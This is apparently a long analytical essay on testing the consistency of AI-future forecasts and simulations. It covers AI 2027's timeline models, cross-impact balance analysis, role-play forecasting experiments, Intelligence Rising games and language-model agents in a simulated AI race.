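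Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps in a story gives the chance of only one path to disaster, here 11%, so a low result doesn't show that the danger is remote. If five other paths led to the same disaster, each with a 5% chance and no overlap, the disaster would have a 36% chance. People who multiply also tend to forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. For instance, once AI has automated coding, the automation of AI research becomes much more likely than it looked beforehand.

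But the reply needs a rule for which futures belong to the class, and it doesn't help readers who judge the class by its most vivid example.

A story can mislead about timing in another way. In the forum discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a commenter recalled that the scenario's "mode" came from repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. The commenter objected that this makes the whole path too fast, because a step can take far longer than expected but can't take less than zero time. Suppose each of ten steps most likely takes 3 months but takes 6 months on average. Adding up the most likely times gives 30 months. If the times are independent and follow a gamma distribution, a common model for waiting times, the most likely total is 57 months.

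### Whether forecasts move as they should

Probabilities should also fit together over time. A forecaster who expects to give a law a higher chance of passing next month should raise the forecast now. Forecasts will still change, but the forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction in advance.

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this into a test of how much forecasts move in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement as the squared change in a probability, (*p*₁ − *p*₀)², and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

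For example, suppose a law has a 40% chance of passing, and an election will change that to 60% or 20% with equal probability. Movement, the squared change in the forecast, is 0.04 either way. Uncertainty, p(1 − p), starts at 0.24 and ends at either 0.24 or 0.16, so it falls by 0.04 on average. The expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty because the average of the possible new forecasts is the old forecast. Over the whole period until the question is settled, total expected movement therefore equals the initial uncertainty, here 0.24. A forecast that kept swinging between 30% and 70% would add 0.16 of movement with each swing, which would suggest that the forecaster was overreacting to news.

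The table gives the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, thought each milestone in automating coding with AI had a 50% chance of being reached.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 (for human-level AI) | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
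| August 2026 | Automated coder, if nobody slows AI down | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody slows AI down | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates moved later during 2025, about 1.5 years earlier in April 2026, and earlier again in August and November. (Lifland's January date is from the April update. The original forecast had mid-2032.)

The milestone changed along the way. An automated coder, which could replace a company's whole coding staff, is slightly less demanding than a superhuman coder, so Lifland's date slipped in 2025 by more than the table shows. A superhuman AI researcher can also replace a company's human researchers, which should be harder than replacing its programmers. If so, the authors' dates for automated coding must now be 2027 or earlier, and the November change was also larger than it looks.

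Press reports exaggerated the 2025 delay in AI Futures Project's forecast. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team complains that newspapers compared its old *most likely* year with its new *median*. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median is later than the most likely year, so this comparison shows a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

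A forecaster's median date can also move later without any inconsistency. If an event has the same chance of happening every month, its median date is always the same distance away, so it moves one month later for every month in which nothing happens. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI moved about two and a half years later, and this kind of drift would explain only nine months of that.

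Augenblick and Rabin's test requires the probability of one fixed event, and Lifland's published ranges allow a rough version. In December 2025 Lifland gave automated coding a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by mid-2032. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, moved the 50% date to January 2030 but left the 10% date at mid-2027. If the December probability rose evenly between its two dates, the chance of arrival by January 2030 was about 30% in the December forecast and 50% in the August one. The movement is 0.04, while uncertainty rose from 0.21 to 0.25.

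That isn't a fault by itself, because the two quantities need to match only on average. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader who asked about this that another year of data should reduce the team's uncertainty on average but could easily increase it. A forecast that starts at 30% should move by a total of 0.21 on average before the question is settled, and this one had moved by less than a fifth of that, which doesn't suggest overreaction.

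Underreaction is a more plausible charge. The project's record lists Kokotajlo's medians for human-level AI back to 2018. Including the 2026 updates, the medians moved earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times. The direction changed twice in ten opportunities. If each direction were a coin toss, two or fewer changes would occur only about 5% of the time. Runs like this suggest a forecaster who takes in news too slowly. The evidence is weak, because some early entries are reconstructions or concern a different milestone, and because it is easy to find a pattern after looking at the data.

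In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi makes the same criticism of the November updates, many of which followed METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi thinks people were catching up on updates they should have made months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their own pace. The forecasters can answer that companies have reasons to exaggerate and that METR's evidence was better. The speed-up was greater than even the project's most aggressive model had predicted, so a large update was reasonable, but it is also reasonable to suspect that the model had been too cautious.

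The reasons for an update are often more informative than its size. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo made two main changes in April. He shortened his estimate of how long AI's coding time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4, largely because of new measurements. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the second change alone brings his date for an automated coder forward by about six months. Outsiders would find that change much harder to check than the first, because no measurement shows what horizon is enough.

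Some of the movement in Lifland's forecasts in 2025 came from correcting errors in the project's first model. Augenblick and Rabin's theory doesn't account for such corrections, because its ideal forecaster never miscalculates. It would be perverse to penalize real forecasters for fixing their mistakes.

In November, Lifland and colleagues also tried something close to the ideal procedure. They kept their model as it was and discarded the simulated histories that didn't match METR's estimate, which is Bayes' rule applied to an ensemble. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Because so few runs had predicted the speed-up, this date depends on a small and unusual part of the ensemble. The team's simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

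Outside forecasters changed their dates less in the spring. In April 2026 FutureSearch brought its median for a superhuman coder forward only from 2032 to 2031. During 2025 the authors' dates had drifted towards FutureSearch's, which seemed to support the outside forecast, but the authors' later updates moved in the opposite direction.

A proper test would follow one event from start to finish. The authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI down. If they publish a probability for that event with each quarterly update, readers can add up the probability's movement when the question is settled in about a year.

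## Whether causes and effects fit together

A forecaster can give a strict national AI law a 30% chance, intense US–China rivalry a 60% chance and a serious AI incident a 20% chance without breaking any rule of probability. But incidents prompt laws, laws may prevent incidents, and rivalry can affect both, so some combinations of the three make more causal sense than others. A simulation that keeps producing combinations that make little causal sense is faulty, even if its probabilities follow the rules.

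### Adding up the influences

Cross-impact balance analysis, or CIB, searches for the combinations that hold together. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published the method in 2006. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page from the Stuttgart institute that developed it, recommends it for subjects that people understand only in qualitative terms but that are too complex to work through in their heads. It has four steps:

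1. List the factors that matter and the states each can take, such as "law" and "no law".
2. Score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). According to Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, the scores can come from published research, from experts or from the analysts' own estimates.
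3. Take one combination of states. For each factor, add up the scores that the other factors' current states give to each of its possible states.
4. Keep the combination if every factor is already in its highest-scoring state, with ties allowed. Then do the same for all the other combinations.

In symbols, the total for state *l* of factor *j* is

θⱼ(*l*) = Σ *C*(*z*ᵢ → *l*), summed over every factor *i* except *j*

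where *z*ᵢ is the current state of factor *i* and *C* is the score.

Here is an invented table for three factors with two states each. It shows how each state on the left affects a national law, high US–China rivalry and a serious AI incident. The scores for the opposite states (no law, low rivalry, no incident) are the same with the sign reversed.

| Current state | Effect on a law | Effect on high rivalry | Effect on an incident |
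|---|---|---|---|
| Law | – | −2 | −2 |
| No law | – | +1 | +1 |
| High rivalry | −2 | – | +1 |
| Low rivalry | +3 | – | −2 |
| Incident | +1 | +1 | – |
| No incident | −2 | 0 | – |

One possible future has no law, high rivalry and no incident. The total for a law is −2 − 2 = −4, so "no law" is well supported. The total for high rivalry is +1 + 0 = +1, so high rivalry is supported too. But the total for an incident is +1 + 1 = +2, so an incident is better supported than its absence, and the combination fails. The next table shows this check for all eight combinations. Its last column shows the result of a simpler pairwise test, explained below.

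| Combination | Total for law | Total for high rivalry | Total for incident | States without support | Survives a test by pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, high rivalry, incident | −1 | −1 | −1 | All three | No |
| Law, high rivalry, no incident | −4 | −2 | −1 | Law, high rivalry | No |
| Law, low rivalry, incident | +4 | −1 | −4 | Incident | No |
| **Law, low rivalry, no incident** | +1 | −2 | −4 | None | No |
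| **No law, high rivalry, incident** | −1 | +2 | +2 | None | Yes |
| No law, high rivalry, no incident | −4 | +1 | +2 | No incident | Yes |
| No law, low rivalry, incident | +4 | +2 | −1 | All three | No |
| No law, low rivalry, no incident | +1 | +1 | −1 | No law, low rivalry | No |

Two futures are consistent. In one, low rivalry allows a law to pass, and both the low rivalry and the law help prevent incidents. In the other, high rivalry blocks the law even after an incident.

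Analysts can also start from an inconsistent combination and repeatedly move every factor to its best-supported state. From "no law, high rivalry, no incident", this leads to the second consistent future in one step. Four of the eight starting points never settle and end up alternating between "law, high rivalry, no incident" and "no law, low rivalry, no incident". This happens because all the factors move at once, so each moves to the state that was best supported before the others changed. Moving one factor at a time would stop the alternation.

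The result depends heavily on the scores. If an expert thought that an incident would strongly promote a law (+3 instead of +1), the second future would no longer be consistent and only the hopeful one would remain. The scores aren't probabilities, so a consistent future may still be unlikely.

### Why checking pairs isn't enough

Morphological analysis, the older method behind several sets of AI scenarios, also starts with all the combinations. Weimer-Jehle explains in a set of slides that its central idea is to check whether the items in each pair are consistent with each other, which experts usually judge. The British government's team cut its 32 combinations to 13 largely in this way.

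Screening scenarios by pairs makes errors in both directions. Suppose an analyst discards every scenario containing a pair in which one state hinders the other by 2 points or more. This test keeps "no law, high rivalry, no incident", which CIB rejects. The lack of a law and the rivalry each make an incident only slightly more likely, so neither reaches the threshold, but their combined effect is enough for CIB to reject the scenario. The test also discards the hopeful future, because legislatures rarely act without an incident (−2). CIB keeps it because low rivalry outweighs that obstacle (+3).

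The Centre for Future Generations reduced this risk by choosing factors that affect one another as little as possible. It started with 25 and dropped those it considered mainly causes or effects of others, such as public backlash and job losses, leaving the nine conditions that make up its 512 combinations. If the nine were independent, there would be no joint pressures to miss. But the Centre rules out a US–China race without automated AI research, so by its own account at least two of them are linked.

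One of the Centre's rules does combine three conditions, excluding futures in which a front-runner is at least a year ahead of everyone, America leads China by less than a year, and there is no international agreement. The first two conditions contradict each other by definition if the front-runner is American, but not if it is Chinese, so the rule depends on the unstated assumption that no Chinese developer gets a year ahead.

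### Futures missing from the climate scenarios

The best-known use of CIB to check published scenarios concerns the emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change released in 2000. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) asked whether the assumptions in the panel's storylines fitted together and whether the scenarios covered the important kinds of future. They used CIB to build a very large number of combinations of the same assumptions and rank them by consistency.

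The four main storylines varied widely in consistency. The ranking also included a type of future the panel had under-represented, in which the world develops by burning a lot of coal and other carbon-intensive fuel. The panel's experts could have run this test before publication, because it doesn't require data on later emissions.

It is less clear whether the gap mattered. Global emissions stayed close to the medium scenarios, so the set has covered the total so far, even without the missing futures. But a planner who used the set to prepare for high emissions had fewer high-emission scenarios to work with than the panel's own assumptions allowed.

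### Tables filled in by simulated experts

The tables grow quickly. Fifteen factors with three states each require 1,890 agreed scores and produce over 14 million combinations to test. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for a task of this size. It simulated five experts who chose the factors for Germany's energy transition to 2050, debated each score and recorded an agreed value with a level of confidence.

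The computer then simulated 10,000 paths from 2025 to 2050. In each path, it added shocks and varied the scores at random, with larger variations where the simulated experts had been less confident. A second panel, also simulated by the model, picked one path, and a third converted it into numbers for energy models. The process takes days, while human workshops take months.

Ross and Ross offer two kinds of validation. They kept the full transcripts, more than 250,000 words, so that anyone can trace a score back to the argument for it. They also used the random changes to test how often a scenario stayed consistent when the scores were somewhat wrong. Both are useful, but neither shows that the scores are right. The study doesn't compare them with scores from human experts filling in the same table, or with what happened. Five experts played by one model may also share the same mistakes,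 even when strongly instructed to disagree.

The chosen path shows that a "consistent" story may contain little causation. In it, German climate policy stays at a medium level until 2040 and tightens in 2045, in time for the final push to net zero. The tightening came from a random draw because the panel had decided that policy would change between periods by chance, not in response to the other factors. The path reaches net zero partly because the second panel had instructions to prefer paths that do. Ross and Ross warn that CIB consistency does not guarantee a coherent narrative and that causal language in the storyline is interpretation.

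They also note that CIB identifies states in which a system settles, so it doesn't model abrupt breaks. This is a serious limit for AI governance, because the most important part of AI 2027 covers a year in which the system never settles.

### The case against the AI 2027 timelines model

In a numerical model, equations represent the causes. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by the blogger and computational physicist titotal, examines the equations behind the forecast of when AI 2027's superhuman coder would arrive. It objects first to the form of the forecast's growth curve.

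The model gave roughly 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve. On this curve, the 80% time horizon started at 15 minutes and first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times (4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on) shrink so fast that even infinitely many of them add up to only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. After *t* months the horizon is

15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58)

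which is about 38 hours after two years and infinite after 45 months.

The date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. If each doubling took a constant 4.5 months, AI would need over 13 years to make up the difference. In the altered model, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

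The authors justified the curve by arguing that successive increases in task length should get easier to master. Someone who can do a 100-year project can probably do a 1,000-year one, whereas going from one day to ten requires new skills. They also suggested that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, though they conceded in their write-up that horizons might never reach infinity. titotal doubted both points and noted that language models learn from examples, which are scarcer for long tasks. The argument about long tasks is plausible, but it supports acceleration in general, not this rate or formula.

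The second objection is that the model implied a larger past speed-up than one of its own forecasters had estimated. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research and would do so more and more. titotal ran the equation for this speed-up backwards and found it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the model's two main forecasters, had estimated that AI tools made progress only 3–30% faster. The equation would have matched that estimate only if the speed-up from a superhuman coder were 1.17-fold.

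Data also influenced the forecast less than readers might have thought. The forecasters preferred a second version of the model, "benchmarks and gaps", whose write-up included a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The code never used this fit and instead used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the fit's 80% interval. Eli Lifland, the other forecaster, said the fit had informed the chosen dates.

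### Six curves and one set of data

METR's data at the time had only 11 points. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. The curves fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other reached a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with an explanation of why it arguably fit the data, and read off when each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland considered enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's was about six weeks of work and Lifland's was ten years. The last column compares the curves with the estimated horizon of 30–40 hours in late 2026.

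| Story | Six weeks | Ten years | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 | Too fast |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 | Too fast |
| The faster growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 | Closest |
| Growth speeds up slowly | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 | Too slow |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 | Too slow |
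| Progress levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never | Ceiling broken |

Eighteen months of events separated curves that the fits could not. The comparisons are rough, but the gaps are large. METR's long-run trend, for example, would have given a horizon of only about two hours. The closest curve is a plain exponential, so the data so far don't require AI 2027's special form of acceleration.

### The reply and the revisions

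Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several, including the misleading graph that later produced two different scores for AI 2027's pace (0.66 and 1.04). They still held their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They said the model gave this more than a 10% chance even without the superexponential curve.

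The AI 2027 forecasters' main defence was that important causes often have no data yet. A model that left out AI's contribution to AI research because nobody had measured it well would in effect set that contribution to zero, which is also a guess. This is a good argument for including the cause, but it doesn't justify an equation that contradicts the forecasters' own estimate of the recent past. Lifland accepted that having so many freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. A commenter argued that if the result is very sensitive to parameters picked by intuition, the forecaster might as well draw the graph by hand. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* partly defends the forecasters, arguing that titotal in several places demands too close a match with past data.

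The forecasters said they had not had time to look closely at the backward run, and that the speed-up seemed reasonable. Six months later, the AI Futures Project replaced the model. The median forecast for a superhuman coder moved from 2027–2028 to 2032, mainly because the team had changed how it modelled the automation of AI research and now expected less speed-up before coding was fully automated. This suggests that titotal had found a real fault. The new model kept superexponential growth but let users choose another curve. The project now argued more firmly that the trend should eventually reach infinity.

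METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was then above the range that even the most aggressive version of the new model gave as likely. The old model seems to have overestimated how much AI helped researchers up to 2025, and the corrected one seems to have underestimated it in 2026. The correction made the model fit the past better but did not improve its predictions for this part of the future.

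A rival model can show how much a forecast depends on a disputed assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out superexponential growth and assumes that AI never fully automates AI research, but it still reaches 99% automation in about 2032. So a forecast of near-complete automation in the early 2030s doesn't need the superexponential curve that titotal criticises most, although a forecast of 2027 might.

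### Hindcasts and tests of one input

titotal's backward run is a cheap form of hindcast. A full one would use only the data, equations and settings that the modeller could have chosen at the past date. The equations are the hard part. A modeller who chose an accelerating curve after seeing growth accelerate in 2024 will get a good hindcast for 2024 whether or not the curve is right. In simulations with language models, leakage creates a similar problem.

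Another test is to change one input, keep everything else the same and check whether the output moves in the right direction. For example, a tester could cut China's supply of advanced chips in a governance simulator and check that its AI companies have less computing power the next year. The tester should choose effects that experts agree on and write down the expected direction first. Experts disagree about whether the cut would slow China down over ten years or push it to build better chips of its own, so neither result would count against the simulator.

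Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, turned this into a procedure called RePair for simulations whose agents are language models. They set up a simulated world in which the outcome has room to rise or fall. They then add one sentence to each agent's description, such as a household's dislike of being in the minority, and predict how it will change the collective result. They pair each run that includes the sentence with a matching run that omits it. Finally, they read the agents' actions to check whether the result came about as they had proposed.

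They tested 23 such rules in four worlds, which covered segregation, contributions to a common fund, group polarisation and the spread of cooperation. For 12 of the rules, the whole 90% interval for the effect lay in the predicted direction. Many of the other 11 had effects too close to zero to tell whether the prediction was right. Different sentences expressing the same dislike of inequality could shift contributions in opposite directions, and moving a sentence within the agent's description could also change its effect. A policy simulator that passes such a test with one phrasing may therefore fail it with another.

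The last step of the procedure revealed a subtler failure. In the world about the spread of cooperation, some rules changed contributions as predicted, but the change appeared in the first round, before agents had seen what anyone else did and so before cooperation could have spread between them. A tester who checked only the direction of the change would have wrongly attributed it to the spread of cooperation.

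### When removing impossible runs changes little

In *Learning and Structurally Validating Simulation Scenario Continuations in Dynamic Graph Systems*, Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo (2026) measured how much it helps to delete runs that break a simulator's own causal rules. They trained a generative model on simulated histories of networks in which services depend on things like power, communications and repair crews. Given the start of a history, the model produced 512 continuations. A separate program then removed those that broke the network's rules, for example by having a service work well while something it depended on had failed.

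| | Small network (9 parts) | Larger network (15 parts) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that broke a rule | 0.3% | 15.6% |
| Calibration error before removal | 0.7414 | 0.0707 |
| Calibration error after removal | 0.7408 | 0.0706 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the model's probability of good service and the probability from the original simulator, after grouping similar forecasts. In the small network, 99.7% of the continuations obeyed every rule, but the calibration error was about 74 percentage points. Removing the few runs that broke a rule could hardly have reduced it. The larger network is a better test of filtering, and deleting nearly a sixth of its runs also left the error almost unchanged.

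The benchmark was another simulator, not real events, so we can't infer much about governance forecasts from the size of the errors. But the same reasoning applies to them. Rules can be used to exclude impossible runs, but not to determine how often each possible run should occur. Rules may also be too strict, since 5% of the original simulator's own histories broke them in the larger network.

The model kept individual values within bounds and rarely got the order of events wrong. Almost all its violations in the larger network involved a part that depended on several others. Screening by pairs also fails when several causes combine.

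### The right outcome for the wrong reason

Copying a result doesn't explain it. The philosopher Carl Craver illustrates this with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can multiply numbers even though people don't multiply that way. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) builds on the idea with a four-level scale for simulations, illustrated with language-model agents on an imaginary social network.

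| Level | What the modellers have added | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents post and reply, and the modellers watch |
| 1 | A measurable target | The agents' opinions split into two clusters, as intended |
| 2 | A hypothesis that links parts of the simulation to real causes | The feed splits opinion by promoting posts that attract attention |
| 3 | Evidence that could prove the hypothesis wrong | Real survey data set the starting opinions, and weakening the feed's effect reduces the split |

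A Level 1 simulation may be good enough for forecasting under familiar conditions, but it can't support a claim about what a new policy would do. If the agents split into camps because of how the modellers worded their instructions, we can't learn what changing a real feed would do by changing the simulated one. Governments mostly want simulations for judging new policies, so the difference between Levels 1 and 2 matters more to them than to forecasters.

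On this scale, the AI 2027 timelines model was probably at Level 2, with some parts at Level 3. It had a measurable target and explicit causes. METR's data supported the starting horizon, but little evidence supported the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time.

The scale's weakness is that Level 3 is easy to reach. Almost any relevant evidence will do, and Zhao and colleagues let each field decide how much is enough. A Level 3 model may also be wrong, because a higher level means only that the model makes more claims that someone could refute. A modeller could get a high grade by attaching some polling data to a poor hypothesis.

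Still, the scale identifies a common mistake. Zhao and colleagues cite a review of 35 social simulations with language models, 22 of which relied mainly on whether people or other models rated the output believable. Many projects also support claims about the society their agents form with proof that the agents work, for example that they remember facts. Such claims require working agents, but working agents aren't enough to establish them. For example, a realistic finance minister in a simulation wouldn't show that the simulated economy responds correctly to a tax.

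## Whether the simulated actors behave like the real ones

A simulation could model the economy's response to every tax correctly and still mislead a government if the simulated finance minister set taxes that no real minister would. Behavioural consistency requires a simulated actor to act in line with its aims and the information it has, and to behave like whoever it represents. The actor can do neither unless it can follow the rules of the exercise.

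### How an actor can meet one demand and fail the next

Suppose a player in a tabletop exercise represents the US president and may make two policy decisions a turn. The player can make two permitted decisions and still not act as the president would. For example, the president's aim might be to stay ahead of China, but the player gives up the lead because they personally would like a treaty. The player might also act on something they overheard from the Chinese team, which a president wouldn't know.

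A player who pursues the right aims with the right information may still act unlike any real president, because the brief may leave out Congress, donors and the next election.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played a committee of the National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. If an organiser accidentally revealed who was behind the attack, the exercise would test a different decision from the one real officials would face.

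### Students who predicted real conflicts

The best evidence that role-players can resemble real decision-makers comes from the forecasting researcher Kesten Green. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) described six real conflicts to people who were unlikely to recognise them, including a nurses' pay dispute and a steel company's argument over a new plant. Participants were asked to choose what the parties had decided from a list of possible decisions.

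Green compared three methods of forecasting the outcomes of conflicts. The first used the unaided judgement of 290 people, who made 207 forecasts. The second used 21 experts in game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choice), who made 99. In the third, 933 people, mostly students, role-played the conflicts in groups and produced 158. Each role-player read a description of one role, then a description of the conflict, and negotiated in character until the group reached a decision or ran out of time. Forecasts from unaided judgement were right 28% of the time, those from game theorists 37% and those from role-play 64%. Picking at random would have been right 27% of the time.

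The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement came almost entirely from one conflict, in which a drug company's directors made a decision affecting consumers whom nobody represented. Without that conflict, 28% of the game theorists' forecasts were correct, compared with 27% for unaided judgement. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped that conflict and added three others. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight conflicts.

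| Conflict | Random choice | Novices' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play by novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
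| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| *Average* | *28* | *31* | *31* | *62* |

The most common role-play decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was correct in three. The 77 academics, students and practitioners who were surveyed expected game theorists to do better, with median guesses of 50% correct for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

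Critics suggested that game theory suits some types of conflict better than others. Green chose the three new conflicts with this in mind, and game theorists improved to 39% accuracy, but role-players reached 63% on the same conflicts. A stronger criticism is that the game theorists don't seem to have built formal models, so the experiments tested game theorists more than game theory. The game theorists were also unpaid volunteers from a list of 558 people.

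Green also compiled most of the lists of options after the conflicts had ended, whereas a real forecaster has to list them before the outcome is known. Even so, when five people later compared the options with what had happened, there were three conflicts for which most of the five thought that no option matched completely.

Role-play also used more labour, about six people per forecast, and some of its advantage may have come from having several people work on the problem. A comparison with groups that discussed the conflict without taking roles would have helped to test this. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, still considered the gains in accuracy unusually large for forecasting research. Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if the methods were equally good.

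The experiments are therefore good evidence that role-play helps predict a single decision in a conflict between a few known parties. Exercises about AI governance are much more ambitious because they cover years of events, involve AI that doesn't exist yet and let players invent their own options.

Organisers could also compare their exercise with a method that takes fewer resources, which is to have experts reason systematically from similar past conflicts. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, put online in 2021, found that experts who did this also did better than chance, though not as well as role-players.

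### What 43 games of Intelligence Rising can tell us

Intelligence Rising has produced almost 200 hours of role-play about AI, but its lessons come from the facilitators' considered recollections rather than counts of what players did. A specialist asked the game's three senior facilitators a structured set of questions about the 43 games they had overseen. The facilitators had also helped to develop the game and write the paper about it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as primarily a teaching exercise, partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI.

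The facilitators identified twelve recurring themes. Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach and fragile, because players struggled to trust one another and deception was common. Sudden crises, such as an interruption in the chip supply, slowed AI down without stopping it.

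The rules probably explain some of these themes. The game puts two governments and two companies in a race, so racing is an expected result. It tracks "cyber power" as a resource, which encourages players to use it. The facilitators found that government policy was slow and reactive, but the game allows only two policy actions a turn. Because these rules apply in every game, a theme's recurrence isn't evidence of how real governments behave.

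Players also had trouble portraying their roles faithfully. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even Americans found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. This matters because one of the paper's themes is that American elections disrupt long-term strategy.

The last of these games took place in July 2024, so events since then offer a rough test.

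| Theme in the games | What has happened since | Match |
|---|---|---|
| American companies and leaders clash over autonomous weapons, then reach agreements | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and went to court, while OpenAI accepted them | Clash yes, agreement only with OpenAI |
| American elections disrupt long-term policy | The Trump administration dropped the previous government's AI export rule | Yes |
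| Government policy is slow and reactive | No replacement for the export rule took effect in 2025, but the Pentagon acted against Anthropic within weeks | Partly |
| Teams often reach the most advanced AI at the same time | In early 2026 the top American companies were an estimated 0–2 months apart | So far |
| Companies side with their own government | Anthropic took its own government to court | Not in this case |

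The theme about autonomous weapons is the most impressive of these, because it is fairly specific and the facilitators recorded it well before the dispute. In 2024 it was easy to predict that governments would be slow and elections disruptive. The prediction that agreements would be fragile can't be checked yet, because governments have signed declarations about AI but no agreement to slow it down.

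### Language models in an AI race

Language models make it practical to repeat a role-play hundreds of times, but a model that plays a game may not understand it. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Humans Are More Diverse* with a simple race between two companies. In each round, a company chooses Safe, which moves it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves it one and a half steps and earns it more right away. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

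The leader wins a prize of 100 but may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of the leader's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Pham and colleagues audit such a simulation at four levels:

1. Does the software apply the rules correctly?
2. Can the model recall the rules, keep track of the race and calculate its payoffs?
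3. Do its choices stay the same when the wording changes but the game doesn't?
4. How does its play compare with that of people?

For the second level, they collected 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model.

| What the model had to do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
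| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen usually couldn't work out where the race stood, but a tester who asked only about the rules would have concluded that it understood the game.

It did badly at the third level too. Pham and colleagues presented the same game through eight stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories led to different play from the neutral version when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. The differences were absent in the first round and grew to 34 percentage points as the race went on, so a test of opening moves would have missed them.

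The researchers compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven other models with 340 from human participants in an earlier experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play. All eleven occurred among the people, but every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns.

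A simulated actor can also match the human average without responding to its opponent as people do. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, almost as often as people did. But the opponent's previous move was by far the best predictor of what people would do next, accounting for 48% of the total weight in a statistical model, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. In a simulated arms race, the model and a person could therefore behave similarly until a rival changed course, then respond differently.

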